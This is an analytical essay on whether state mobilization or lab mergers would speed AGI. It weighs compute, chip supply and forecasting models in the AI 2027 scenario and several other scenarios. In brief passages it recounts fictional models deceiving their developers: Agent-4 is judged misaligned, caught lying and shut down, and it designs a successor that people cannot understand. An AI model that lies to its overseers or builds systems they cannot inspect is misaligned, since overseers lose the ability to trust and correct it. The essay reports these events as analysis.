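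*AI 2027* forecast that China would have 3 million H100-equivalents, or 12% of the world's compute, in mid-2026. That looks fairly accurate if rented chips are included. Without them, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million, or 9%.

Beijing could not easily nationalize the rented chips. More than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's total is in foreign data centers, and Beijing has no power to move it to a site like Tianwan. Smuggled chips would be easier to seize but hard to use in a large cluster, because Nvidia would not service the cluster. That leaves about 1.4 million H100-equivalents of Chinese-made and legally imported chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, with 1.9 GW of power. OpenAI was already close to the size that the CDZ reaches in February 2027.

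Electricity supply would not limit a Chinese national project. Rhodium Group calculates that by 2030 China could power data centers equivalent to 280 GW of American hardware, or about 110 GW after allowing for less efficient Chinese chips. China would therefore not need to put the CDZ at the world's largest nuclear plant to get enough power.

Chips are the main constraint. In the scenario, China adds about 3.3 million H100-equivalents in six months of 2027. Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese factories could make the processors for 1.2 million to just over 6 million Huawei Ascend chips in all of 2027, depending on how many of the processors work and how much factory capacity goes to AI. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate for the 910C, that would be roughly 0.9 million to 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Even the upper figure is only about 2.3 million per six months, which is too slow for the scenario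 unless newer Ascend chips are much more powerful than the 910C or imports and smuggling fill the gap.

A shortage of memory could reduce output further. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which moves data to the processor very quickly, and American export controls ban its sale to China. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT was aiming to mass-produce one type in 2026, but Rhodium Group considers its ability to do so unproven. Merging China's laboratories would not relieve either shortage.

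American export policy could change China's supply of AI compute faster. Nvidia sold the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market, until tighter controls halted the sales in April 2025. Huawei then overtook it as China's largest source of AI compute, at least on paper. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia was preparing in April 2026 to export the H200, which does more than six times as many operations a second as the H20. According to ChinaTalk, the H200 orders appear stuck in regulatory limbo. A million H200s would add about a million H100-equivalents, more than a third of ChinaTalk's total, while a merger of Chinese companies could not add any compute.

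### How far Chinese models lag

Rhodium Group reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023. It measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. AI 2027 puts the gap at six months in mid-2026, which is within that range.

The time between comparable model releases can understate how far one company trails another, because companies often keep their best models private for a time. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. They think DeepSeek was more than a month behind, because OpenAI probably had a model as good as R1 a few months before it released o1.

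Chinese developers have stayed this close despite a growing disadvantage in compute. American AI companies spent 5 times as much as Chinese ones on data centers in 2022 and 2023, and 10 times as much in 2025. Rhodium Group finds that Chinese companies narrowed the capability gap over the same period. Better algorithms explain part of this. For example, Moonshot AI reportedly improved the training efficiency of its Kimi K3 model by about 25% with a single design change. Chinese companies made these gains without merging, which suggests that they can find or copy good ideas while competing with one another.

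Those companies still blame a lack of compute for the remaining gap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters (the weights a model uses at each step). He said Chinese developers were limited to tens of billions because they lacked the compute to train larger models. A merger might help with this, since a single project could use several companies' chips in one large training run.

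Chinese companies have also learned from American models through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. If Chinese models stay close partly because they copy American ones, the size of the lag is a poor measure of what Chinese state support has achieved, as it is after the theft of Agent-2. Rhodium Group thinks it will remain hard to tell how much China's progress depends on American technology without better information about who rents the chips and who distills the models. Distillation becomes less useful as a follower catches up, so a merged Chinese project would still need its own chips and research to get ahead.

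## AI 2027: the United States merges its AI companies

In *AI 2027*, China starts bringing its AI companies together in mid-2026. The United States doesn't merge its own until November 2027, and does so in only one of the scenario's two endings. By then AI has sped up research so much that even a large gain in compute saves little calendar time.

### From a defense contract to an oversight committee

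In late 2026 the Department of Defense begins contracting directly with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, though its procurement process slows the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify an Other Transaction Authority agreement, which avoids many of the usual procurement rules. The agreement carries a DX rating, the highest priority the department can give an order. They chose this arrangement to be concrete and are not confident in it. A DX rating might help OpenBrain get equipment ahead of other buyers, but it doesn't speed up anything in the scenario.

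OpenBrain has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. Kokotajlo and Lifland list ways the government can help the company, such as cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing its competitors. Of these, cutting red tape is the most likely to make AGI arrive sooner, but they don't estimate by how much.

In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and other agencies. Officials care most about its hacking ability, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, and a staffer drafts a memo with options from business as usual to a full takeover. Advisers from the technology industry tell the President that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", evidently because they expect a takeover to slow OpenBrain down. He follows their advice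 and settles for adding security requirements to OpenBrain's contract.

China steals Agent-2 soon afterward, and the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. In July the trailing American companies lobby for rules that would slow OpenBrain, but the President already supports the company.

By August, AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 25 times as fast, and the White House starts to plan for an arms race. It tightens chip export controls, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centers. It also prepares to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain if China threatens the American lead. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%.

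In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest model, may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. After a public backlash, the government amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee that includes several government employees and the company's leaders. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down when employees protest. The committee gives the government a say in OpenBrain's decisions, but OpenBrain gets no additional chips.

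The committee then votes on whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue, and the government never uses the DPA plan. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

### The merger

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, a model that reasons in plain English so people can see what it is planning. Safer-1 is less capable, speeding up algorithmic progress 20-fold compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent is catching up.

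In November the President carries out the DPA plan to protect OpenBrain's lead. He first negotiates with the leaders of the other companies, who want to keep their power and distrust OpenBrain's safety record. They accept what the AI Futures Project calls "soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The President then uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, now sit on the Oversight Committee.

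Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the merger is legally possible because the companies' leaders cooperate: they don't sue, and they accept token payments for the chips. This avoids much of the legal difficulty of using the DPA, but shareholders might still object. Dean forecasts 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2027, at a cost of about $15,000 each, so 30% of them would be worth around $450 billion.

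The United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute, but OpenBrain ends up with only 50%. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the other 20% is in small clusters, runs critical applications, or is too hard to gather and secure.

Dean's forecast suggests that OpenBrain could reach 50%. He expects Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to use about 45% of the world's compute for AGI development by the end of 2027, and OpenBrain would need two-thirds of that to gain 30 percentage points. But the other companies would already be using these chips to develop AGI, so the merger concentrates AGI research without adding chips to it. OpenBrain would also learn little from its rivals' models, which in July are only approaching what its own automated coder could do in January.

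The timing is harder to believe. OpenBrain's share rises to 50% within a month, while China takes about a year to move 60% of its compute to the CDZ. OpenBrain connects its own data centers with billions of dollars' worth of fiber-optic cable, and it would need similar links to use its rivals' chips in the same training run. It could run small experiments on those chips without the links, but it would still have to secure each site.

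### Why the merged project finishes later

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 | OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and starts over |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally | The merger raises OpenBrain's share of compute to 50% |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | OpenBrain and DeepCent have similar AIs |
| January 2028 | — | Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October |
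| April 2028 | — | Superintelligence (Safer-4) |

Superintelligence arrives four months later in the ending with the merger because OpenBrain decides to rebuild its AI in a safer form, not because of the merger. The AI Futures Project did not publish a version with only one of these changes, so the four-month difference is the delay from rebuilding minus any time the merger saved. If the merger saved two weeks, for example, rebuilding caused a delay of four and a half months.

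The extra compute has no obvious effect on the dates. In the race ending, OpenBrain takes two months to get from October's version of Agent-4 to superintelligence. In the slowdown ending, it starts from a similar level in January and takes three months, even though it has a much larger share of the world's compute. Safety checks probably explain the difference. Agent-4 designs its successor without making sure that people can understand it, while the merged project's researchers let a model design the next one only once they are convinced it is safe.

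In the race ending, race pressure prevents this pause, so superintelligence arrives sooner. Those who want to keep using Agent-4 warn the committee that a slowdown would sacrifice the two-month lead over DeepCent. China's nationalization helped shorten that lead, so it may have contributed to the decision not to pause. By the scenario's dates, avoiding the pause saves about four months, far more than the merger seems to save.

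But the race accounts for at most part of the four months, because DeepCent is equally close in the slowdown ending, where the committee votes the other way. A longer lead doesn't guarantee a pause. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November, and China offers major concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. The President rejects the offer because the United States is winning.

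On the other hand, a pause without any rival might have lasted longer than four months. When OpenBrain builds Safer-4 in the slowdown ending, some people beg for more time to check it, but the project continues because DeepCent is so close.

Mobilization also doesn't make the superhuman coder arrive any sooner. OpenBrain builds it in March 2027, and before then the government provides only the defense contract and some security staff. According to Dean, OpenBrain starts training Agent-2 in April 2026, months before that contract.

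### The implied speedup

The AI Futures Project doesn't say how much time the DPA plan would save, but its figures allow an estimate. Raising OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50% multiplies its compute by 2.5. At Dean's growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, this jump is equivalent to:

12 × ln(2.5) / ln(3.4) ≈ 9 months of compute growth

Since compute accounts for about half of AI progress, this equals about 4.5 months of ordinary total progress. But in August 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 25 times as fast as they would without AI, while its compute grows at the usual rate. Averaging 25 and 1 gives total progress at about 13 times the normal pace. At that pace, OpenBrain would make 4.5 months of ordinary progress in about 11 days, which is the time the merger saves.

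The same merger would save more time if it happened earlier:

| Date of merger | AI R&D progress multiplier | Total progress compared with normal | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 2 | 1.5 times | 3 months |
| February 2027 | 3 | 2 times | just over 2 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 times | 25 days |
| August 2027 | 25 | 13 times | 11 days |
| November 2027, with Safer-1 | 20 | 10.5 times | 13 days |

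The President rejects nationalization in February. A merger then could have brought superintelligence forward by about two months, but the superhuman coder by at most one, because OpenBrain builds it in March anyway. Officials become frightened enough to want a merger only after most of its value is gone.

These figures depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project thinks the progress it describes during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. If total progress in August were five times slower, the merger would save about seven weeks.

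### What the estimate leaves out

This calculation treats the merger as a one-time gain, after which OpenBrain continues at its old pace. But OpenBrain would keep the extra chips and could use them for experiments, the part of its research most limited by compute. Dean expects the leading company to raise the share of compute it uses for experiments from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027. Even with 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at about 50 times human speed, OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as normal, because the copies have to wait for experiments.

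If 2.5 times as much compute made research 2.5 times as fast, a merger in August would cut the four months left before superintelligence to 1.6, saving about 2.4 months. A merger in November, with a month left in the race ending, would save about 18 days. The actual savings would probably be smaller, because researchers run their most promising experiments first and learn less from additional ones.

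Training runs could also finish sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that Agent-4 takes about three weeks to train on a large part of OpenBrain's cluster. With 2.5 times as many chips, the same run might take eight or nine days, saving just under two weeks.

This estimate of the saving may be too low, because AI 2027 seems to give OpenBrain far too many chips. The calculation assumes 100 million H100-equivalents, which is Dean's forecast for the entire world at the end of 2027. Dean gives the leading company an average of only 12 million in the third quarter. The run requires 4 × 10^28 FLOP, which would take 12 million chips about three months. A merger could then save almost two months if OpenBrain needed a new run of that size and could spread it across its rivals' data centers.

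Other omissions make the estimate too high. OpenBrain would need time to move its software, secure the new sites and settle who is in charge, but the calculation assumes it does all this overnight. If the transition took engineers and chips away from research for even two weeks, it could cancel out the gain from a merger in August. AI could do much of this work, but people would still have to negotiate with the companies and inspect the buildings.

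### Why a fivefold advantage shows so little

The merged project has five times as much compute as DeepCent. In February 2028 its model, Safer-3, speeds up algorithmic progress 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's model. The one-third difference between these speedups doesn't show how much faster five times the compute makes research.

The multiplier measures only the boost from AI. A company with five times as many chips could run more experiments even without AI, so its multiplier would apply to a faster starting pace. Two companies with the same multiplier could therefore progress at very different speeds.

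OpenBrain had given up its best model in October, while DeepCent continued without a similar break. The two projects were about level in December, so February's gap between 200 and 150 had opened in two months. American cyberattacks and the need to defend against them were also slowing DeepCent, by about 25% in December and 40% in February. The AI Futures Project doesn't say how much of the gap comes from these attacks and how much from compute.

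In a footnote, the AI Futures Project calls its multipliers "highly uncertain estimates". It assumes that a company can't get much beyond a multiplier of 25 unless its AI is better than the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them. The multipliers of 200 and 150 therefore depend largely on each AI's judgment, which the number of chips affects only indirectly.

### Whether the speedup is argued or asserted

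The merger in *AI 2027* could plausibly cause a speedup because it would give OpenBrain more compute, the resource that most limits its research. But the officials in the story adopt the DPA plan to stay ahead of China, not to get superintelligence sooner. Taking chips from other American companies could help OpenBrain keep that lead even if superintelligence arrived no earlier.

The implied speedup of under two weeks depends on the AI Futures Project's multipliers and its rule that compute accounts for half of progress. Generous assumptions about experiments raise the speedup to about two and a half months for a merger in August.

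The scenario also lacks a clear counterfactual for the merger. The companies stay separate in the race ending, but OpenBrain also keeps using Agent-4. The AI Futures Project says it explored many other branches while writing. A branch that differed only in the merger would have directly shown what effect the project expected the merger to have.

The evidence is strongest for how much compute a merger could gather. Dean bases his forecast on reported chip purchases and companies' spending plans, though he warns that public information is limited. There is much weaker evidence that the merger would succeed or speed up research. The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible outcome. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the slowdown ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. In that ending, OpenBrain gives up its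 lead and needs a way to recover, which the merger provides.

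## Government action in the AI 2027 authors' timeline models and in later scenarios

*AI 2027* depicts a Chinese and an American mobilization, but the models its writers use to forecast dates include neither. The writers often adjust the models' results for omitted factors, but none of their stated reasons is that a government would speed up the work.

The story's dates don't come from a calculation that includes a merger. In Filan's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. They tried to depict the government involvement they thought most likely. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they made few changes as their forecasts developed. He describes the timelines forecast as mainly an explanation of their reasoning.

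### The forecasts of April 2025

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) use two models to predict when the superhuman coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of coding task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In early 2025 the best AI system could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and they estimate that this length doubles every 4.5 months. The other model starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for harder skills, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback.

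Both models allow for AI speeding up its own development, but neither has an input for government help. They also exclude large catastrophes, major supply disruptions, and slowdowns imposed by governments or chosen by companies.

Lifland and Jurkovic then adjust the results for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and macroeconomics. They don't say how many months either one shifts the forecasts. After adjustment, all three forecasts at publication were later, including one from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The commentary *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* notes that both teams gave significant probability to some other factor greatly delaying the superhuman coder.

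| Forecast | Forecaster | Model's result | After adjustment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2027 or 2028 | 2030 | Possible errors in the models |
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | 2027 | 2028 | Factors outside the models |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | 2032 | 2033 | Factors outside the models |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Possible errors; limited training data |
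| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | — | Same median, wider range | Arguments in both directions |
| August 2026 | Lifland | — | Later | Possible errors; limited training data |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | — | One month earlier | Progress compared with *AI 2027* |
| August 2026 | Halstead | 70% by January 2030 | 60% by January 2030 | Model seems too confident |

Government money could change one assumption in the 2025 model. Lifland and Jurkovic expect compute to grow half as fast from 2029, because companies will struggle to keep increasing their spending if the superhuman coder hasn't arrived. They also halve the progress due to human researchers from about 2028, as hiring slows.

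If compute and algorithms each account for half of progress, and both slow by half, total progress also slows by half. A government that restored only the growth of compute would raise the pace to three-quarters of its original level. That is 1.5 times the slowed pace, so it would save four months for every year of work left at that pace. This calculation ignores AI's help with research. The saving also applies only if AI arrives later than in the scenario, where private companies develop a superhuman coder in 2027.

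A few months is small compared with the model's errors. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The bug had moved the median by about nine months. Lifland's May 2025 revisions to both models pushed their medians back by 15 to 18 months. The largest revision allowed for diminishing returns to research, and none of them concerned government.

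### The AI Futures Model and its April update

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these models with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the Automated Coder, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model also covers the later stages, in which AI learns to choose experiments well and eventually takes over research.

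The model takes compute and human labor as inputs, so a merger would have to be modeled as a sudden increase in the leading project's chips and staff. The AI Futures Project now expects both to grow more slowly than it assumed for *AI 2027*, and this change alone delays the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about a year. That suggests the forecast is fairly sensitive to resources, though the one-year figure combines the effects of chips and staff.

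Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for mistakes in the model. His instinct to do this had worked well with the previous model, though he adjusted by less this time. He also worried that companies would run short of good training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but gave more weight to both very early and very late dates.

Lifland adjusted one part of the forecast toward faster progress, raising from 43% to 60% the probability that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. His main reason was that AI could automate chip design, chip production and much of the economy. A wartime government might also try to increase chip production, but Lifland attributes the increase to AI.

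The forecast timelines became much shorter in April 2026, again for technical reasons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to a newer version of the time horizon data from METR, an organization that tests AI models, and added results for recent models. They also concluded that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

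### What "technically feasible" covers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible". Its earlier materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some had assumed the opposite. They decided that leaving out such slowdowns would make the forecasts more informative than guessing how much governments would intervene.

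Taken literally, this condition would include a state project. If a government could bring AGI forward by merging companies or paying for more chips, the fastest feasible path would include those measures. A forecaster who shortened the timeline further to account for a state project would be counting its effect twice.

But the AI Futures Project explains the condition only as the absence of slowdowns, and gives government intervention to slow AI as its example. The model's inputs also don't describe an all-out national effort. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, notes that they date from the previous December and that he now expects more investment in AI. Inputs that may be too low even for private companies can hardly represent the most a government could achieve.

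The forecasts are therefore best understood as dates for private development without government restrictions. They are a reasonable baseline for measuring how much a state project would speed up development, provided the calculation also subtracts any delays the project causes. A government that merged the laboratories would probably also impose security rules and approval requirements, which are excluded from the forecasts.

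The August update introduced a simple model that shows what a speedup would require. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially:

months to the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder at around May 2028.

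A government project could shorten this only by reducing the doubling time. Cutting the doubling time from five months to four would bring the Automated Coder forward by about four months, but would require overall progress to be 25% faster. If the whole gain came from compute, and compute accounts for half of progress, compute would have to grow more than sixfold a year instead of 3.4-fold. By the time the Automated Coder arrived, the project would have about 2.4 times as many chips as it otherwise would. That is close to the 2.5-fold increase OpenBrain gets from its merger in *AI 2027*.

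The full model could give a better estimate. It now simulates the leading company's training runs, because a company has to retrain its AI before it can benefit from new algorithms. The AI Futures Project made this change while studying ways to slow AI down, and says it can now predict the effects of policies that reduce compute. Someone could also use the model to estimate the effect of a merger by increasing compute, but the August update doesn't report such a test.

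The retraining change might also make a late merger more valuable than in the original scenario, because it makes very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely, which leaves more time for the merger to save.

### How reality compares with AI 2027

The AI Futures Project also compares the pace of real events with the pace in *AI 2027*. In April 2026 it estimated that reality was moving about 65% as fast as the story. By August it had raised the estimate to 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, the 21 months between the story's publication and the start of 2027 would take 28 months, and the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo calculates that at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

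The forecasts about China's position were more accurate than the forecast about its government. Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months, compared with six in AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project still considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute. But it concludes that the events of "China Wakes Up", the chapter in which nationalization begins, have not happened. Its members say they aren't experts on China, but they think they would probably have heard if the Communist Party had consolidated the country's AI projects.

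The absence of nationalization doesn't explain why progress has been slower than in AI 2027. In that scenario, China only begins to merge its companies in mid-2026 and American companies stay separate until late 2027, so neither merger could have affected most of the period that the AI Futures Project graded. Part of the apparent shortfall comes from a lower starting point, because the forecasters now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed.

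The grade shows that AI progress can reach most of the predicted speed without a merger in either country. It can't show how much faster a state project would have been, but it will become more useful for that question if the scenario's 2027 events happen without one.

### State action in three other scenarios

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 scenario, gives the US government a larger role than *AI 2027* does. Its writers worked with the AI Futures Project through MATS, a research training program. In the scenario, OpenBrain has two American competitors, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, each about a month behind. Congress requires the companies to give the Department of Energy their best models for security testing, and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. In October 2027, the President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4.

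China has secretly obtained Agent-4 and takes the lead in November. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, whose AI seems more trustworthy. As in *AI 2027*, the government merges companies to recover from a safety shutdown, though here it ordered the shutdown itself.

This scenario can't show whether the merger makes superintelligence arrive sooner, because the writers kept *AI 2027*'s timeline. They wanted to change only a few things at once, and they think many of the same events could happen in 2030 or 2035. But the story does complicate any estimate of the speedup, because Elaris and NeuroMorph merge in October without a government order. If companies would combine anyway, a state merger adds only the chips and researchers outside the private deal.

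In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, posted within days of *AI 2027*, political decisions delay superhuman AI past the end of the decade. A trade war cuts off much of America's supply of Taiwanese chips. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their factory. The US President then limits the share of chips that OpenBrain can use for itself, to leave enough for other industries.

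China, by contrast, pools its resources to overtake the United States. But it can't replace the lost chips quickly, and the new factories that both countries start will take more than four years to build. China's mobilization helps DeepCent catch up, but superhuman AI doesn't arrive any sooner than in *AI 2027*. The chip limit accounts for only part of the delay, since the factory's destruction would have slowed every company even without the limit.

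The author accepts most of *AI 2027*'s technical assumptions and calls the difference between the timelines primarily political. But some of it is technical. DeepCent's best model speeds up research only threefold because its copies think too much alike, while OpenBrain's speedup in *AI 2027* reaches tenfold by June 2027. Politics therefore explains less of the delay, which is at least two years, than it first appears to. The author calls this future a "semi-plausible" alternative and doesn't think it is the most likely one.

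Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures that differ mainly in how well the US government keeps advanced chips and American models from Chinese companies. In one, the government tightens export controls, spends more on enforcement and restricts distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028. In the other, it leaves loopholes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

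Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028 in both futures. The policies delay China but don't make the first such AI arrive sooner. American companies don't merge in either future. China's main mobilization is a national campaign to get businesses and the state to use AI, rather than a single project to build it.

Anthropic doesn't show how it calculated the lead of 12 to 24 months, but it cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The world's stock of AI chips is growing 2.25-fold a year, so an elevenfold advantage equals about 35 months of growth. Halving this to allow for algorithmic progress gives a lead of about 18 months, in the middle of Anthropic's range. The lead would be shorter if AI had already sped up research, or if Chinese companies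 kept copying American models. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.

As in *AI 2027*, a close race could also discourage companies and governments from slowing down for safety. Weaker export controls might then speed up American as well as Chinese development, but Anthropic doesn't estimate by how much.

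## Epoch AI's estimate: an "AI Manhattan Project" brings compute forward by two years

Berg and Ho estimate that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. The run would use 500 times the compute of xAI's Grok 3, the largest run they knew of in July 2025, and about 10,000 times that of GPT-4. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project don't explicitly say how much time a government project would save.

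Berg and Ho define an AI Manhattan Project as one that the US government starts, that consolidates private AI resources such as compute, and that invests as large a share of GDP in compute as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program took at its peak. They focus on physical limits, so they assume the project has enough money and political support. They leave open how secret it would be and how much it would rely on private companies.

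### The spending calculation

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, a share equal to about $122 billion today. NASA's budget reached about 0.8% during Apollo, or $244 billion today. Berg and Ho use the larger figure and assume the AI project spends it every year for three years.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Spending per year | $244 billion |
| Share of spending that goes to hardware | 0.8 |
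| Three years of purchases, with 30% more performance per dollar each year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 |
| Performance per dollar | 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second |
| Gain from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 2 |
| Length of the training run | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) |
| Utilization | 0.4 |

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' maximum speed that a training run achieves. Multiplying all the inputs gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The hardware would be equivalent to about 17 million H100s.

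Berg and Ho describe this result, too, as about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, but it is closer to 6,000 times. If the AI project spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, it would get half as much compute. That would shorten its lead by only six months, assuming compute normally quadruples every year.

The schedule is tight. Three years of spending that end in December 2027 would have had to begin in January 2025, six months before Berg and Ho published the estimate. The last year supplies the most compute, 42% of the total, because chips improve. A 100-day training run would have to start by late September 2027 to finish that year.

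### The chip-stock check

Berg and Ho check this result by estimating how many AI chips the United States would have anyway. They value the existing hardware at about $99 billion, based on Nvidia's data center revenue in 2023 and 2024, the US share of AI compute, and depreciation over four years. They then extrapolate Nvidia's sales to estimate average spending on new hardware at about $230 billion a year. Together, this hardware would equal about 27 million H100s. The count excludes Google's own chips, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

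Berg and Ho say that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. With the utilization and number format from the spending calculation, they would perform 1.9 × 10^29, close to the paper's headline figure. Reaching 3 × 10^29 would require about 64% utilization, and Berg and Ho don't explain the difference.

The check also shows that the project's budget adds little. Companies were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year, which Berg and Ho acknowledge is in line with the $244 billion they assume for the project. A project of this size would therefore take over chips that companies would have bought anyway.

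If the government's $244 billion came on top of private spending, and factories could meet the demand, the project would have about 44 million H100-equivalents instead of 27 million. At fourfold yearly growth, the additional chips would equal only about four months of growth. Private spending has since passed the Apollo program's share of GDP. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, though this may include some ordinary business computing.

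### Where the two years come from

Berg and Ho attribute about one of the two years to consolidation alone. They explain in a footnote that it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute even if the government could not speed up power construction.

The conversion formula supports this. A jump of that size equals 12 to 14 months of growth if compute normally grows fourfold a year, and 10 to 12 months if it grows fivefold.

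Consolidation explains only about one year of the two-year lead. If training runs grow fourfold each year, a two-year lead requires a run 16 times larger, and consolidation provides only a four- to fivefold increase. New spending can't explain the other year, because it matches the private trend. The remaining increase seems to come from using a larger share of the chips for a single run. The footnote on consolidation assumes that the largest run uses the same share of the project's compute as before, while the main estimate puts all 27 million H100-equivalents into one run.

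Epoch AI's later *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that, on current trends, the largest training run in late 2027 will need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The national project would use almost 11 times as many. At the current growth rate, an increase of that size would take 18 to 21 months, slightly less than Berg and Ho's two years.

Pooling in the estimate therefore both gathers chips from many owners and commits them all to one job. Only the gathering clearly needs a government. A company can already devote more of its own chips to one large run, but it also needs them for experiments and customers. The national project would have to suspend those uses for 100 days, including many unrelated to AGI, such as recommending posts on social networks.

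### How much power the project needs

Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 GW. They start from a server with eight H100s, which draws 10,200 watts, and add 10% for cooling and other overhead. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need about 38 GW. Berg and Ho assume that newer chips do 40% more arithmetic per watt each year, which brings the total down to about 18.5 GW. They then multiply by the utilization of 0.4 to get 7.4 GW.

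This last step is probably a mistake. Utilization measures how much arithmetic a chip completes, and a chip running at 40% utilization still uses far more than 40% of its maximum power, because it also has to move data between its memory and processors, exchange results with other chips, and stay powered while it waits. The average draw might be somewhat below 18.5 GW, since servers don't always run at their rated power. But an operator has to plan for the peak, and Berg and Ho compare their figure with the capacity of power plants.

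Epoch AI's later work also supports the higher figure. The *Methodology* for its data center database multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, without reducing the result for utilization. It then adds a peak overhead of 20% to 40% for cooling and other equipment, which is more than Berg and Ho add.

The 18.5 GW estimate can also be checked against actual data centers. The largest by computing capacity, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Its computing equipment can draw about 946 megawatts (MW), or 630 watts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 17 GW before cooling. Adding Berg and Ho's 10% overhead brings the total close to 18.5 GW. Chips installed in 2027 should be more efficient. If Meta's planned Hyperion data center meets its projections, it will need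 about 440 watts per H100-equivalent, and a project with the same hardware would need 12 GW before cooling.

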